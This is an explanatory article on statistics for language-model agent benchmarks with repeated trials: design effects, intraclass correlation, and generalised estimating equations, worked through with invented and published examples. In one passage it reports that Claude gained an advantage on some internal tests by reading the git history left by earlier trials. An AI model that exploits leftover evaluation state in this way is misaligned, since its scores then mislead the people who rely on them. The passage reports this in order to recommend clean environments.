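# Generalised estimating equations for repeated trials in language model benchmarks

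## What does a benchmark with repeated trials measure?

A language model benchmark is a list of questions with a rule for scoring the answers. Many benchmarks now test agents, which are language models that use software to run code, search the web or edit files. An agent may pass a question on one run and fail it on another, so evaluators often run it several times on every question. The resulting scores are grouped by question, but the textbook formula for the margin of error is meant for independent scores. A generalised estimating equation (GEE) is a regression method for grouped data. It estimates average success rates and calculates their margins of error from the groups rather than the individual scores.

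### One row per trial

Take an invented benchmark of six questions, on which two agents, A and B, each make four attempts per question. The results fill 48 rows. These are the eight rows for question 3:

| Question | Agent | Trial | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | A | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | A | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | A | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | B | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | B | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | B | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | B | 4 | 0 |

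A trial is one attempt by one agent at one question, scored 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses the word in the same sense but calls a question a task. We write $n$ for the number of questions and $K$ for the number of trials per agent on each question, so here $n=6$ and $K=4$. The score of agent $a$ on trial $k$ of question $i$ is $Y_{iak}$.

An agent is a model together with its scaffold, the software through which it acts, and an agent's score depends on both. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three models in two scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues graded by unit tests. Devstral-2 resolved 63.5% of the issues in a minimal scaffold and 34.9% in another called R2E-Gym, so a score reported for Devstral-2 is incomplete unless the scaffold is named.

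Real tables have the same columns but many more rows. The LessWrong post *terminal bench leaderboard rankings luck or skill* used 52,104 trials from the public results of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks with at least five tries at each.

### Why the score changes from trial to trial

Much of the variation between trials starts when the model generates text. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a decoder draws one. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes how these draws affect an agent. The drawn tokens become an action, such as a search, and the result is added to the text that the model reads before the next draw. One different token early on can therefore change the rest of the run.

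Bjarnason and colleagues give the example of two runs of the same agent on a bug in Django, a web framework. The runs produced identical reasoning for the first 93 tokens. At token 94, one turned to searching for a certain class and the other to checking the source code. The first run then looked inside a single file, put its patch in the wrong place and failed. The second searched a whole directory, found the right place and passed.

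Both runs were at temperature 0, where the decoder always takes the most probable token, so in theory the output is deterministic. But computers round their arithmetic, and the rounding varies with the hardware and with how a server batches its requests. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, compared temperature-0 answers under twelve runtime configurations and attributed the shifts in token probabilities to floating-point error. Using temperature 0 to reduce an agent's variability can also change the performance being measured. In the SWE-bench runs, DeepSWE-preview resolved 31.4% of the issues at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at 0.

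An evaluator who uses a model hosted by someone else controls even less. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) ran six pairings of agent software and model 52 times each on one machine-learning task, scored on a continuous scale. The typical standard deviation between identical runs was 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 difference between the best and worst of the six averages. They had pinned the software versions and model names, but the build, load and routing behind a hosted model can change at any time, so the variation they measured includes the effects of any such changes.

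Tools and environments can also change between trials. In *DynamicMCPBench* (2026), a benchmark built on live tool servers, replaying recorded tool calls gave identical results only 33% of the time. Almost all the other calls still worked but returned something different. The share of identical results was 90% for developer tools and between 19% and 25% for scholarly and government search. Because of this variation, the benchmark scores agents against stored results. *Fara-1.5* (2026), which covers web-browsing agents on live sites that change from day to day, reports averages over three runs. Buchanan, Linderman and Re audited Terminal-Bench 2.0 in *Benchmarks as Software* and count drift in outside software among the defects that such benchmarks accumulate after release. Even a closed environment can differ between trials if earlier trials leave something behind. Anthropic saw Claude gain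 an advantage on some internal tests by reading the git history of earlier trials, and recommends starting each trial from a clean environment.

The grader can also add variation. Many benchmarks use a second language model as judge, and its verdict on the same answers can change between runs. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) held two models' answers to 500 prompts fixed and reran the same judge with the same instructions at temperature 0. The verdict (win, tie or loss) changed on 21.2% of the prompts, although the overall score moved by only about one point. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which has agents write follow-ups to scientific papers, averages four passes of its judge.

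How much the judge contributes depends on the benchmark. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), which concerns the design of molecular cloning experiments, had a second model repeat the grading. The two models agreed on 99.3% of trials for tasks with experimental records and on 84.4% for construction tasks. In *AgentLens* (2026), a study of coding agents, five runs of one agent with an identical setup varied mainly because the agent reached a verified final state in some runs and not in others. That check accounted for 60.5% of the variance in the overall index, far more than anything the judges contributed.

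### The success rate

All of these sources end up in the single digit $Y$. The success rate $p_{ia}$ is the probability that agent $a$ scores 1 on a fresh trial at question $i$ under the same conditions, with the same tools and the same kind of grader. Nobody observes it directly. The natural estimate is the fraction of trials that passed:

$$\hat p_{ia}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}Y_{iak}$$

For the invented benchmark the fractions are as follows.

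| Question | Agent A | Agent B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4/4 | 4/4 | 0 |
| 2 | 4/4 | 3/4 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 2/4 | 2/4 | 0 |
| 5 | 1/4 | 0/4 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 0/4 | 0/4 | 0 |
| Mean | 0.583 | 0.417 | 0.167 |

With only four trials per question, the estimate for any one question is imprecise. An agent whose true success rate on a question is 0.2 fails all four trials 41% of the time, so B's two zeros do not prove that it can never answer questions 5 and 6.

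Published results also mix settled and unsettled questions, in varying proportions. Of the 32 test points in *AgentLens*, the agent passed 15 in all five runs, failed one in all five, and had mixed results on the other 16. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 tried five times to attribute each of 1,240 Reddit comments to its author. It was right every time on 25.0% of them, wrong every time on 63.2%, and mixed on 11.8%, but it gave the same answer in all five runs for only 32.6%. So on most of the comments it always got wrong, its answers varied between runs but $Y$ did not, because every wrong answer scores 0.

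The benchmark score is the mean over questions:

$$\hat p_a=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat p_{ia}$$

Agent A's average pass rate across questions is 0.583. If every question has the same number of trials, this equals the share of all A's trials that passed (14 of 24) and the average score A would have received over four separate runs of the benchmark. Evaluators often call it pass@1. They can also use the same trials to estimate pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all $k$ succeed. For DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym, Bjarnason and colleagues put pass@1 at 34.4%, pass@5 at 52.9% and pass^5 at 15.5%. A GEE fitted to the scores of individual trials estimates pass@1.

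### Standard error, confidence interval and the difference between agents

Agent A's mean would differ on another six questions. Estimating by how much requires an assumption about where the questions came from. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, assumes that they are a random draw from an infinite, unseen population of possible questions, and that the aim is to learn the agent's mean over that population, $p_a$. The benchmark score $\hat p_a$ is an estimate of $p_a$.

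The population is hypothetical, sometimes obviously so. Lee and colleagues chose their 15 research problems partly by whether they could recruit a first or last author of the original paper and whether its experiments ran in code alone. Such a list represents, at best, problems that would pass the same filters. But we have to assume some such population to infer anything about questions outside the list. An evaluator may want only the accuracy on the fixed list, which *New Report*, an announcement from the US standards agency NIST, treats as a separate target.

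The standard error is the typical distance between the estimate and the population mean, if one imagines drawing new questions and running the trials again, over and over. One can estimate it from the spread of the question averages:

$$\mathrm{SE}(\hat p_a)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\hat p_{ia}-\hat p_a\right)^2}$$

For agent A, the squared deviations add up to 0.833. Dividing by $6\times5$ and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.167. The sum has one term for each of the six questions, based on that question's average, rather than one for each of the 24 trials. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, here from 0.26 to 0.91. The 95% means that if we drew many new sets of questions and computed an interval from each, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the population mean.

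The difference between A and B is 0.167, and comparing them requires its standard error. Both agents attempted the same six questions. In this case, Miller recommends subtracting the scores question by question, as in the last column of the table above, and applying the formula to those differences. This gives a standard error of 0.083. If the agents had answered unrelated sets of questions, the two variances would add, and the standard error would be $\sqrt{0.167^2+0.167^2}=0.236$. Subtraction gives a smaller standard error because it removes variation in difficulty that affects both agents. For example, question 1 is easy for both and question 6 is hard for both. The interval for the difference shrinks from (−0.30, 0.63) to (0.003, 0.33), which just excludes zero.

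That exclusion of zero is weak evidence, because the multiplier 1.96 is suited to a large number of questions. With the multiplier for six questions, about 2.57, the interval would include zero. Much larger benchmarks leave similar doubts. In the LessWrong analysis of Terminal-Bench 2.0, 24 of the 25 adjacent pairs on the leaderboard differed by no more than noise.

### Odds and logistic regression

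To compare two agents, evaluators can subtract one's success rate from the other's. To compare several agents, or languages and prompts as well, they use regression, an equation that predicts the score from other columns of the table. Ordinary linear regression fits a straight line, which can predict impossible success rates such as 1.1. Logistic regression avoids this by fitting the log-odds of success, which have no upper or lower limit and always convert back to a rate between 0 and 1.

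The odds of success are $p/(1-p)$, the chance of passing divided by the chance of failing. Agent A passed 14 trials and failed 10, so its odds are 1.4; agent B's are 10 to 14, or 0.714. Odds cannot fall below zero but have no upper limit. Their natural logarithm, the log-odds, has no limit in either direction, and a success rate of one half corresponds to log-odds of 0. On this scale a straight line can do no harm. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, a statistical framework from the UK AI Security Institute, start from the same equation for pass-or-fail scores. With a single predictor it reads

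$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_0+\beta_1x$$

The variable $x$ is 0 in agent A's rows and 1 in agent B's. Fitting the equation means choosing the coefficients $\beta_0$ and $\beta_1$ that make the observed scores most probable. This gives $\beta_0=0.3365$, which is A's log-odds, and $\beta_1=-0.6729$, which is B's log-odds minus A's. Adding the two coefficients gives B's log-odds, −0.3364. Raising $e$ to that power gives odds of 0.714, and dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives B's success rate, $0.714/1.714=0.417$. This equals B's mean in the table because an equation with one free coefficient per agent can match both averages exactly.

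A coefficient on its own is easy to misread. Raising $e$ to the power −0.6729 gives an odds ratio of 0.51, so B's odds of success are about half of A's, but its success rate is 71% of A's. The effect of the same coefficient on the success rate also depends on the starting rate. It amounts to 17 percentage points between A and B, but it would lower the rate of an agent that passes 95% of the time by four points, to about 91%.

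### The cluster identifier

The fit above used only the agent and score columns, so it would have been the same if the 48 trials had concerned 48 different questions. To account for the grouping, the analyst specifies a cluster identifier, the column that identifies which rows belong together. In the invented benchmark this is the question column, which sorts the 48 rows into six clusters of eight, with four trials by each agent in each cluster. The trial column would not work because the trial number is only a label, and trial 2 on question 3 is ordinarily no more related to trial 2 on question 4 than to any other trial. An analyst who merges two benchmarks must also relabel the questions, or question 1 of the first will be in the same cluster as question 1 of the second.

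In *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026), each model makes five attempts at each of 15 tasks under three conditions. This gives 225 rows per model, but only 15 clusters when the rows are grouped by task. The responses in a cluster don't have to be strict repeats. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026) contains 3,464 responses to 433 questions, because four models answered each question once in English and once in Persian, and the analysis puts all eight responses to a question in one cluster. Luettgau and colleagues describe repeats nested within questions, questions within subdomains and subdomains within domains, so more than one column could define the clusters, though the question is the usual choice.

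## Why are repeated trials on one question not independent?

In the invented benchmark, agent A passed 14 of its 24 trials. The textbook standard error for 24 independent pass-or-fail scores, $\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/24}$, is 0.10, but the calculation from question averages gave 0.167. The textbook figure is too small because two trials on the same question tend to have the same result. So 24 trials on six questions give a less precise estimate of the population pass rate than 24 trials on 24 questions would.

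### Trials share the difficulty of their question

*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) models a benchmark as two random steps. The evaluator draws a question from the population, which fixes the agent's success rate on it. The agent then attempts the question repeatedly, passing each time with that probability. In the paper's example, the population has two questions. The agent passes the hard one 20% of the time and the easy one 80% of the time. The evaluator draws the hard one with probability 0.75 and the easy one with probability 0.25, so the agent's average success rate is 0.35.

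Suppose the evaluator draws a question without knowing which of the two it is, and runs the agent on it twice. The first run has no effect on the second, but a pass on the first is evidence that the question is the easy one, raising that probability from 0.25 to 0.57. The probability of a pass on the second run therefore rises from 0.35 to 0.54. Both runs pass 19% of the time, whereas two independent trials with a success rate of 0.35 would both pass 12% of the time.

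Trials can be independent given the question and still be correlated across the benchmark. An evaluator interested in only one question can treat its repeats as independent draws with a fixed probability of success. The correlation appears when the evaluator treats the questions as a sample from a larger population, because that probability is then random and shared by every trial on the same question. Runs can also affect one another directly, for example through files that an earlier trial left behind, which would add dependence beyond the shared difficulty.

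### The variance of the benchmark score

For a single agent we can drop the agent label. Let $p_i$ be its success rate on question $i$, $p$ the mean of these rates over the population, and $\tau^2$ their variance. One trial on a randomly drawn question scores 1 with probability $p$, so its variance is $\sigma^2=p(1-p)$. Two different trials $k$ and $l$ on question $i$ both pass with probability $p_i^2$, which gives

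$$\mathrm{Cov}(Y_{ik},Y_{il})=E[p_i^2]-p^2=\tau^2$$

The within-question correlation is $\rho=\tau^2/\sigma^2$. For one agent, this is the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between questions. In the two-question example, $\tau^2$ is 0.0675 and $\sigma^2$ is 0.2275, so $\rho$ is 0.30. The correlation is 0 for an agent that guesses at random on four-option questions, because its success rate is the same on all of them, and 1 for an agent that always passes some questions and always fails the rest. Shared difficulty cannot make $\rho$ negative, because $\tau^2$ is a variance.

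The average of $K$ trials on one question involves $K$ variances and $K(K-1)$ covariances:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p_i)=\frac{1}{K^2}\left[K\sigma^2+K(K-1)\rho\sigma^2\right]$$

The questions are independent draws, so averaging over $n$ of them divides this by $n$. The result can take two forms:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p)=\frac{\sigma^2}{nK}\left[1+(K-1)\rho\right]=\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{K}\right)$$

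In the first form, $\sigma^2/(nK)$ is the variance that $nK$ independent trials would give. The bracket is the design effect, the factor by which clustering multiplies that variance. The second form separates two sources of error. The first, $\sigma^2\rho/n$, comes from the choice of questions, and only more questions can reduce it. The second, $\sigma^2(1-\rho)/(nK)$, comes from randomness in individual trials and shrinks as either $n$ or $K$ grows. Zhang, Cai and Chen (2025), in *Beyond the Singular*, derive the same split, and Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the two parts data noise and prediction noise.

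For example, a benchmark with 100 questions, five trials per question, an accuracy of 0.60 and $\rho=0.6$ has $\sigma^2=0.24$. An analyst who treats the 500 trials as independent gets a standard error of $\sqrt{0.24/500}=0.022$. The design effect is $1+4\times0.6=3.4$, so the correct standard error is $0.022\times\sqrt{3.4}=0.040$. The 500 trials give the same precision as 147 trials on 147 different questions. A 95% interval built from the smaller standard error would contain the population mean only about 71% of the time.

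With one trial per question, the standard error would have been 0.049. Unlimited trials on the same 100 questions would reduce it only to $\sqrt{0.24\times0.6/100}=0.038$, so five trials achieve most of the possible reduction.

If the evaluator wants only the agent's accuracy on these 100 questions, the choice of questions adds no error. The standard error is then $\sqrt{0.24\times0.4/500}=0.014$, and more trials can shrink it toward zero. The pooled figure of 0.022 is therefore too large for this fixed list, although it is too small for the population of questions. Wang criticises the confidence intervals published with Terminal-Bench because they count only the variation between runs. Those intervals are suitable if the evaluator cares only about those tasks, which Wang accepts as reasonable when, for example, the questions are important open problems.

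Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 trials each, drawing the tasks' success rates evenly between 0 and 1. Pooling the trials gave a standard error of 0.025, while the correct one was 0.073. When they increased the trials to 100 per task, the pooled error kept shrinking, but the correct one still reflected that there were only 20 tasks.

### Miller's resampling argument

Much of current practice starts from Miller's 2024 paper. Miller recommends computing the standard error from question averages and raising $K$ until the trial variance divided by $K$ is small compared with the variance between questions. Beyond that point, more trials hardly change the standard error. In terms of $\rho$, $K$ should be well above $(1-\rho)/\rho$.

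Miller's example has pass-or-fail scores and success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1. The variance between questions is then 1/12 and the average trial variance is 1/6. They add up to 1/4, so $\rho$ is one third. Compared with a single trial per question, two trials reduce the variance of the benchmark score by a third, four by a half and six by five ninths. Resampling can reduce the variance by at most two thirds, which would make the confidence interval 42% narrower.

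The same passage warns against computing one standard error from all $KN$ answers, where $N$ is the number of questions, because several answers to one question are not independent. Miller calls the resulting standard error inconsistent, in the technical sense that it stays too small by the same factor however many questions the evaluator adds.

Miller also explains why lowering the temperature is a poor substitute for resampling. Suppose a model answers true-or-false questions with success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature 0 it always gives its more probable answer, so it always passes half the questions and always fails the rest. The variance between questions triples, from 1/12 to 1/4, and $\rho$ rises from one third to 1. A single trial per question is as noisy as before, but repeating it adds no information. Wang observed a similar shift in comparisons between pairs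 of models on CRUXEval, a test of code reasoning. Most of the noise came from the questions at temperature 0.2 and from the trials at 0.8, while the total was about the same.

Assuming an even spread of difficulty simplifies the algebra but probably understates $\rho$ for many benchmarks. Wang found that the U-shaped Beta$(p,1-p)$ distribution fits question-level success rates well, which means a model nearly always passes or nearly always fails many of the questions. This distribution has $\rho=1/2$ at any accuracy, so unlimited trials per question would halve the variance compared with a single trial.

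Sampling more answers per question reduces the standard error by varying amounts, as the formula predicts. Zhang and colleagues compared the standard error from one answer per question with that from 50. For Llama 3.1 8B on MuSR, a set of 756 reasoning problems, the standard error fell from 1.65 to 1.00 percentage points. For the larger 70B model on IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions, it fell only from 1.64 to 1.42. The 70B model's success rates were more concentrated near 0 and 1.

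### The ICC on GAIA and FRAMES

The most detailed measurements for agents come from *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, a 2026 workshop paper by Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues. They ran most agents 64 times per question on two benchmarks, GAIA and FRAMES. GAIA has three levels of difficulty, and its 165 questions require reasoning and tool use. FRAMES tests whether an agent can find and combine facts from several documents, and they used a random sample of 50 of its questions. Another language model judged the answers, and runs longer than 120 seconds counted as failures.

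These are their GAIA results for two models with web search, with the ICC as estimated from 2, 8 and 64 trials per question:

| GAIA level | Model | Accuracy | ICC, 2 trials | ICC, 8 trials | ICC, 64 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (53 questions) | GPT-4o | 22.7% | 0.648 | 0.587 | 0.561 |
| 1 | GPT-5 | 62.3% | 0.797 | 0.779 | 0.774 |
| 2 (86 questions) | GPT-4o | 23.2% | 0.706 | 0.675 | 0.662 |
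| 2 | GPT-5 | 54.2% | 0.774 | 0.754 | 0.745 |
| 3 (26 questions) | GPT-4o | 6.6% | 0.428 | 0.341 | 0.304 |
| 3 | GPT-5 | 44.2% | 0.686 | 0.636 | 0.629 |

On FRAMES, the ICC ranged from 0.496 to 0.735 across eight agents. These values are high compared with those in other fields that use the design effect. In trials that assign whole groups of students to a teaching method, most ICCs lie between 0 and 0.20, according to *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*.

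Every estimate in the table falls as trials accumulate, and most of the decline follows from the formula Mustahsan and colleagues use. They estimate the variance between questions by the variance of the question averages, which still include some random variation from individual trials. With $K$ trials, the estimate is too high by about the trial variance divided by $K$. Wang subtracts this amount and finds the correction essential when $K$ is small. Mustahsan and colleagues attribute the decline to regression to the mean and conclude that the ICC settles after 8 to 16 trials on levels 1 and 2 and after about 32 on level 3.

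For Agent A in the invented benchmark, the variance of the six question averages is 0.167, and the average variance between trials on the same question is 0.139. Without the correction, the ICC is $0.167/(0.167+0.139)=0.55$. The correction subtracts $0.139/4$ from the variance between questions, which lowers that variance to 0.132 and the ICC to 0.49. *Review of sample size determination methods for the intraclass correlation coefficient* sets out the standard analysis of variance estimator, which includes the same subtraction.

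The bias closely accounts for the GAIA figures. If the estimates from 64 trials are nearly right, the uncorrected formula should give about 0.80 for GPT-5 on level 1 with two trials, and about 0.35 for GPT-4o on level 3 with eight. The reported values are 0.797 and 0.341. An evaluator can therefore remove most of the drift with arithmetic instead of running 32 trials per question. The number of questions still limits precision. *How should a cluster randomized trial be analyzed?* points out that ICC estimates are often very imprecise when there are few clusters, and level 3 has only 26 questions.

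The paper is also inconsistent about pooling. Mustahsan and colleagues cite Miller's warning and say they use question averages for this reason, but they recommend the pooled standard error for an agent's accuracy, $\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/(nK)}$ in the notation used here. For GPT-5 on level 1, with an ICC of 0.774 and 64 trials, the design effect is $1+63\times0.774=49.8$, so the formula's standard error is too small by a factor of $\sqrt{49.8}$, or about seven.

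Nearly all the intervals in the paper's tables match those calculated from question averages, so the mistake mainly affects readers who copy the formula. For GPT-5 on level 2, the table gives a margin of ±9.3 percentage points, whereas the formula would give ±1.3.

Some published intervals pool repeated trials as if they were independent. Alvarado Gonzalez, Bruno Hernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Do Repetitions Matter?*, ran eight models three times on 105 mathematics problems. They report an accuracy of 79.7% for Grok-4, with an interval from 74.9% to 83.8%, which is what 315 independent attempts would give. But they also estimate Grok-4's ICC at 0.77 or more in most settings. With an ICC of 0.77, the margin would be about 7 percentage points either side instead of 4.5.

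### Consistent agents gain less from extra trials

A high ICC is usually a good sign in an agent, but it makes repeated trials less informative. Mustahsan and colleagues imagine two agents that both score 73%, one with an ICC of 0.66 and the other with 0.30. The first is more consistent, so if it passes a question once, it will usually pass it again. For the same reason, an evaluator learns little from a second trial on that question.

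On 100 questions with one trial each, both agents have a standard error of 0.044. With unlimited trials per question, it would fall to 0.036 for the consistent agent and 0.024 for the erratic one. The erratic agent's standard error falls further because most of its noise comes from variation between trials on the same question, which repetition averages out. Repeating the same questions does not reduce the noise from which questions the evaluator drew, and this is the main source of noise in the consistent agent's average.

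$K$ repeats on a question are also equivalent to $K/[1+(K-1)\rho]$ independent trials, a number that never exceeds $1/\rho$ however large $K$ becomes. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) had seven models judge answers to reasoning questions ten times each. On the set in which half the answers were correct, the ICCs lay between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten ratings were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones.

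The ICC is a fair way to compare agents' consistency only when their accuracy is similar. On GAIA level 3 it rises from 0.304 for GPT-4o to 0.629 for GPT-5, which Mustahsan and colleagues read as a dramatic improvement in consistency. But their variance figures imply that GPT-5's results varied more from trial to trial, with a trial variance of about 0.094, against 0.044 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o failed almost every trial, so its scores varied little overall, and most of that variance came from occasional lucky passes. The ICC for pass-or-fail outcomes depends on the success rate, so *How should a cluster randomized trial be analyzed?* recommends estimating the ICC separately for each arm of a randomized trial.

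This undermines another recommendation in the GAIA and FRAMES paper, that developers replacing one agent with another should trust a gain in accuracy only if the ICC also rises. On FRAMES, accuracy rose from 63.5% for GPT-4o with search to 77.3% for GPT-5 with search, while the ICC fell from 0.735 to 0.496. GPT-5 had the narrower confidence interval, partly because of its lower ICC. Whether the gain in accuracy is real depends on the standard error of the difference, though a developer may well prefer a predictable agent.

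### Spending a budget on questions or on trials

An evaluator who can afford a fixed number of trials, $B=nK$, can rewrite the variance as

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p)=\frac{\sigma^2\rho}{n}+\frac{\sigma^2(1-\rho)}{B}$$

The second term is the same however the evaluator divides the budget. The first shrinks with every additional question, so the best plan for estimating the population mean is to use as many questions as possible, with one trial each. These are the standard errors for 500 trials in the earlier example, with an accuracy of 0.60 and $\rho=0.6$:

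| Questions | Trials per question | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 0.022 |
| 250 | 2 | 0.028 |
| 100 | 5 | 0.040 |
| 50 | 10 | 0.055 |

Mustahsan and colleagues reach the same conclusion for a budget of 400 trials. In their calculation, four trials on each of 100 questions give a standard error 68% lower than 40 trials on each of ten. They assume that the variance between questions is five times the trial variance, a higher ratio than any they measured. The advice doesn't depend on that ratio, because the reduction would still be 61% at the lowest ICC in their study, 0.304.

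The calculation assumes that another question costs no more than another trial, which holds only while there are unused questions. An evaluator who has run all 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 can only write new ones or repeat the old ones. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) compared ways of allocating a fixed number of calls on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test. Asking every question three times with the same prompt gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of the best allocation. Asking more questions once each reduced the error until the questions ran out. Varying the wording of the prompt then reduced it further, eventually to half of what it was at that point.

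If more trials can be run but no new questions can be added, a pilot with a few trials per question can show whether the extra trials are worth running. *cua-speedrun* (2026), a benchmark for the speed of agents that operate a computer, includes five runs of GPT-6 Astra on 50 tasks. The agent got full credit on 42 tasks in all five runs, on two tasks in four runs, and on six tasks in none. That implies a $\rho$ of about 0.93. One run would have given a standard error of 4.8 percentage points and all five give 4.6, so the last four runs barely improved the precision of the estimated population mean.

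Repeats have other uses. Estimating $\rho$ requires at least two trials on some of the questions. Extra trials often help more when comparing agents, because subtracting one agent's score from another's removes much of the effect of shared question difficulty. They also make rankings on a fixed list of questions more stable. In Alvarado Gonzalez and colleagues' study, 10 of 12 single-run rankings put at least one pair of models in a different order from the three-run majority, and using two runs removed about 83% of these reversals. But all the runs used the same 105 problems, so the more stable ranking may not hold for new problems.

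New questions improve precision this much only if they are drawn independently. Ten variants of one template can have a similar difficulty, much as ten trials on one question do. Qiu (2026) applies the same design effect to such variants in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*.

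## How does a generalised estimating equation account for the dependence?

The design effect corrects the standard error of one agent's average when every question has the same number of trials. A regression can have many coefficients, for agents, languages or prompts, and no single correction fits all of them. *Longitudinal data analysis using generalized linear models* (Liang and Zeger, 1986) gives a general method. Liang and Zeger had medical studies in mind, such as one that records the severity of children's respiratory disease every three months for 18 months. Each child corresponds to a question in a benchmark, and each visit to a trial. The method works equally well with other kinds of cluster. In *Analysis of multicenter clinical trials with very low event rates*, the clusters are treatment centres and the rows are patients.

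Liang and Zeger wanted to avoid a full probability model for the repeated scores, which would have to give a probability to every possible pattern of passes and failures within a cluster. The eight trials on each question of the invented benchmark have 256 possible patterns. Normally distributed measurements are easier to model because their means, variances and correlations determine the whole distribution, but few comparable models existed for pass-or-fail data. They therefore modelled only the average score and treated the correlation as a nuisance, which affects the standard errors but is not itself of interest. They accept that this may be the wrong approach when the correlation is the subject of the study, as when an evaluator measures an agent's consistency.

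For a small example, suppose that one agent makes three attempts at each of four questions:

| Question | Scores | Passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 1, 1, 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

The agent passed 6 of its 12 trials, a success rate of 0.5. If the trials were independent, the standard error would be $\sqrt{0.25/12}=0.144$.

### The mean and the working covariance

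A GEE for pass-or-fail scores starts from the same equation as logistic regression. For trial $k$ on question $i$, with predictors $x_{ik}$, it is

$$\log\frac{\mu_{ik}}{1-\mu_{ik}}=x_{ik}'\beta$$

Here $\beta$ is the list of coefficients, and $x_{ik}'\beta$ multiplies each predictor by its coefficient and adds up the results. The marginal mean $\mu_{ik}$ is the success rate for trials with those predictor values, averaged over all questions in the population. It is not the agent's success rate on question $i$. In the earlier population of one hard and one easy question, the success rates were 0.20 and 0.80, but the marginal mean was 0.35.

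*Knowledge After Collapse* (2026), a study of how context and wording affect a language model's answers, uses a regression of this kind. One of its experiments varied how much of the earlier conversation the model saw. The regression predicts whether each of 635 answers is correct from the context variant, the language model and the dataset, with the answers clustered by question. With the full history, the odds of a correct answer were 0.055 times the odds in a fresh context, so a 50% success rate in a fresh context would correspond to about 5% with the full history. The four-question example has no predictors, so $\beta$ contains only an intercept, $\beta_0$, and $\mu$ is the same for all 12 trials.

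A generalised estimating equation also uses a variance function, which gives the variance of a score from its mean. For a pass-or-fail score it is $v(\mu)=\mu(1-\mu)$, which must be correct if the mean is correct. For other kinds of score, the analyst has to choose a function. *The R Package geepack for Generalized Estimating Equations* (Halekoh, Højsgaard and Yan, 2006) lists several, including one for counts that sets the variance equal to the mean.

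The analyst also chooses a working correlation matrix, $R$. It has one row and one column for each trial in a cluster, and each entry is a provisional guess at the correlation between two trials. An independence structure sets every off-diagonal entry to zero. An exchangeable structure sets them all to the same number, $\alpha$, which suits repeated trials because their numbering is arbitrary. Liang and Zeger also describe structures for visits ordered in time, where neighbouring visits are more alike than distant ones.

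The working covariance combines the variances with the guessed correlations:

$$V_i=A_i^{1/2}\,R(\alpha)\,A_i^{1/2}$$

The grid $A_i$ has the variances $v(\mu_{ik})$ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The formula multiplies each correlation by the standard deviations of the two trials concerned. With $\mu=0.5$ and $\alpha=1/3$, every question in the example has

$$V_i=\begin{pmatrix}0.250&0.083&0.083\\0.083&0.250&0.083\\0.083&0.083&0.250\end{pmatrix}$$

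The general method also allows a scale factor in $V_i$, for scores that vary more than the variance function implies. This factor equals 1 for single pass-or-fail scores.

### The estimating equation

Ordinary logistic regression picks the coefficients that make the observed scores most probable. That isn't possible here, because a mean and a correlation do not determine the probability of a whole pattern of scores, as Heagerty, in *Categorical Data and Estimating Equations*, a set of lecture notes, points out. Liang and Zeger instead choose the coefficients that solve

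$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}D_i'\,V_i^{-1}\,(Y_i-\mu_i)=0$$

$Y_i$ is the column of scores on question $i$, and $\mu_i$ is the column of success rates the regression predicts for those trials. The difference $Y_i - \mu_i$ is the column of residuals, which are positive for passes and negative for failures. If the predicted rates are too low, the residuals add up to more than zero.

$D_i$ has a row for each trial and a column for each coefficient. Each entry is the rate at which the trial's predicted success rate changes as that coefficient increases. In a logistic regression, the entry for the intercept is $\mu(1-\mu)$. The prime turns the rows into columns, so the product contains one number per coefficient. The equation is therefore a set of equations, one for each coefficient.

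The inverse matrix $V_i^{-1}$ gives less weight to scores with a high variance. When $\alpha$ is positive, it also gives less weight to each trial in a cluster, because correlated trials contain partly overlapping information. The equation then sums over all $n$ questions.

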